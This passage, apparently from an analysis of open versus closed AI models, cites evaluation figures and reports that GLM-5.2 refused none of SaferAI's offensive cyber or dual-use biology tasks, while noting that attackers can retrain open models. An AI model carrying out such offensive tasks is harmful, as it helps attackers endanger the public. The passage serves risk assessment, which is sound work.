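Some of the most useful comparisons are missing. A participant in the forum discussion *how far behind are open models* noted that METR had last evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025. That model, Kimi K2, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes (its "50% time horizon").

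All of these figures are for models as their developers released them, so they can understate how useful an open model is to an attacker. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. An attacker can also train GLM-5.2 on whatever material they have. An open model that is a few months behind a closed one may therefore already be more useful to an attacker.
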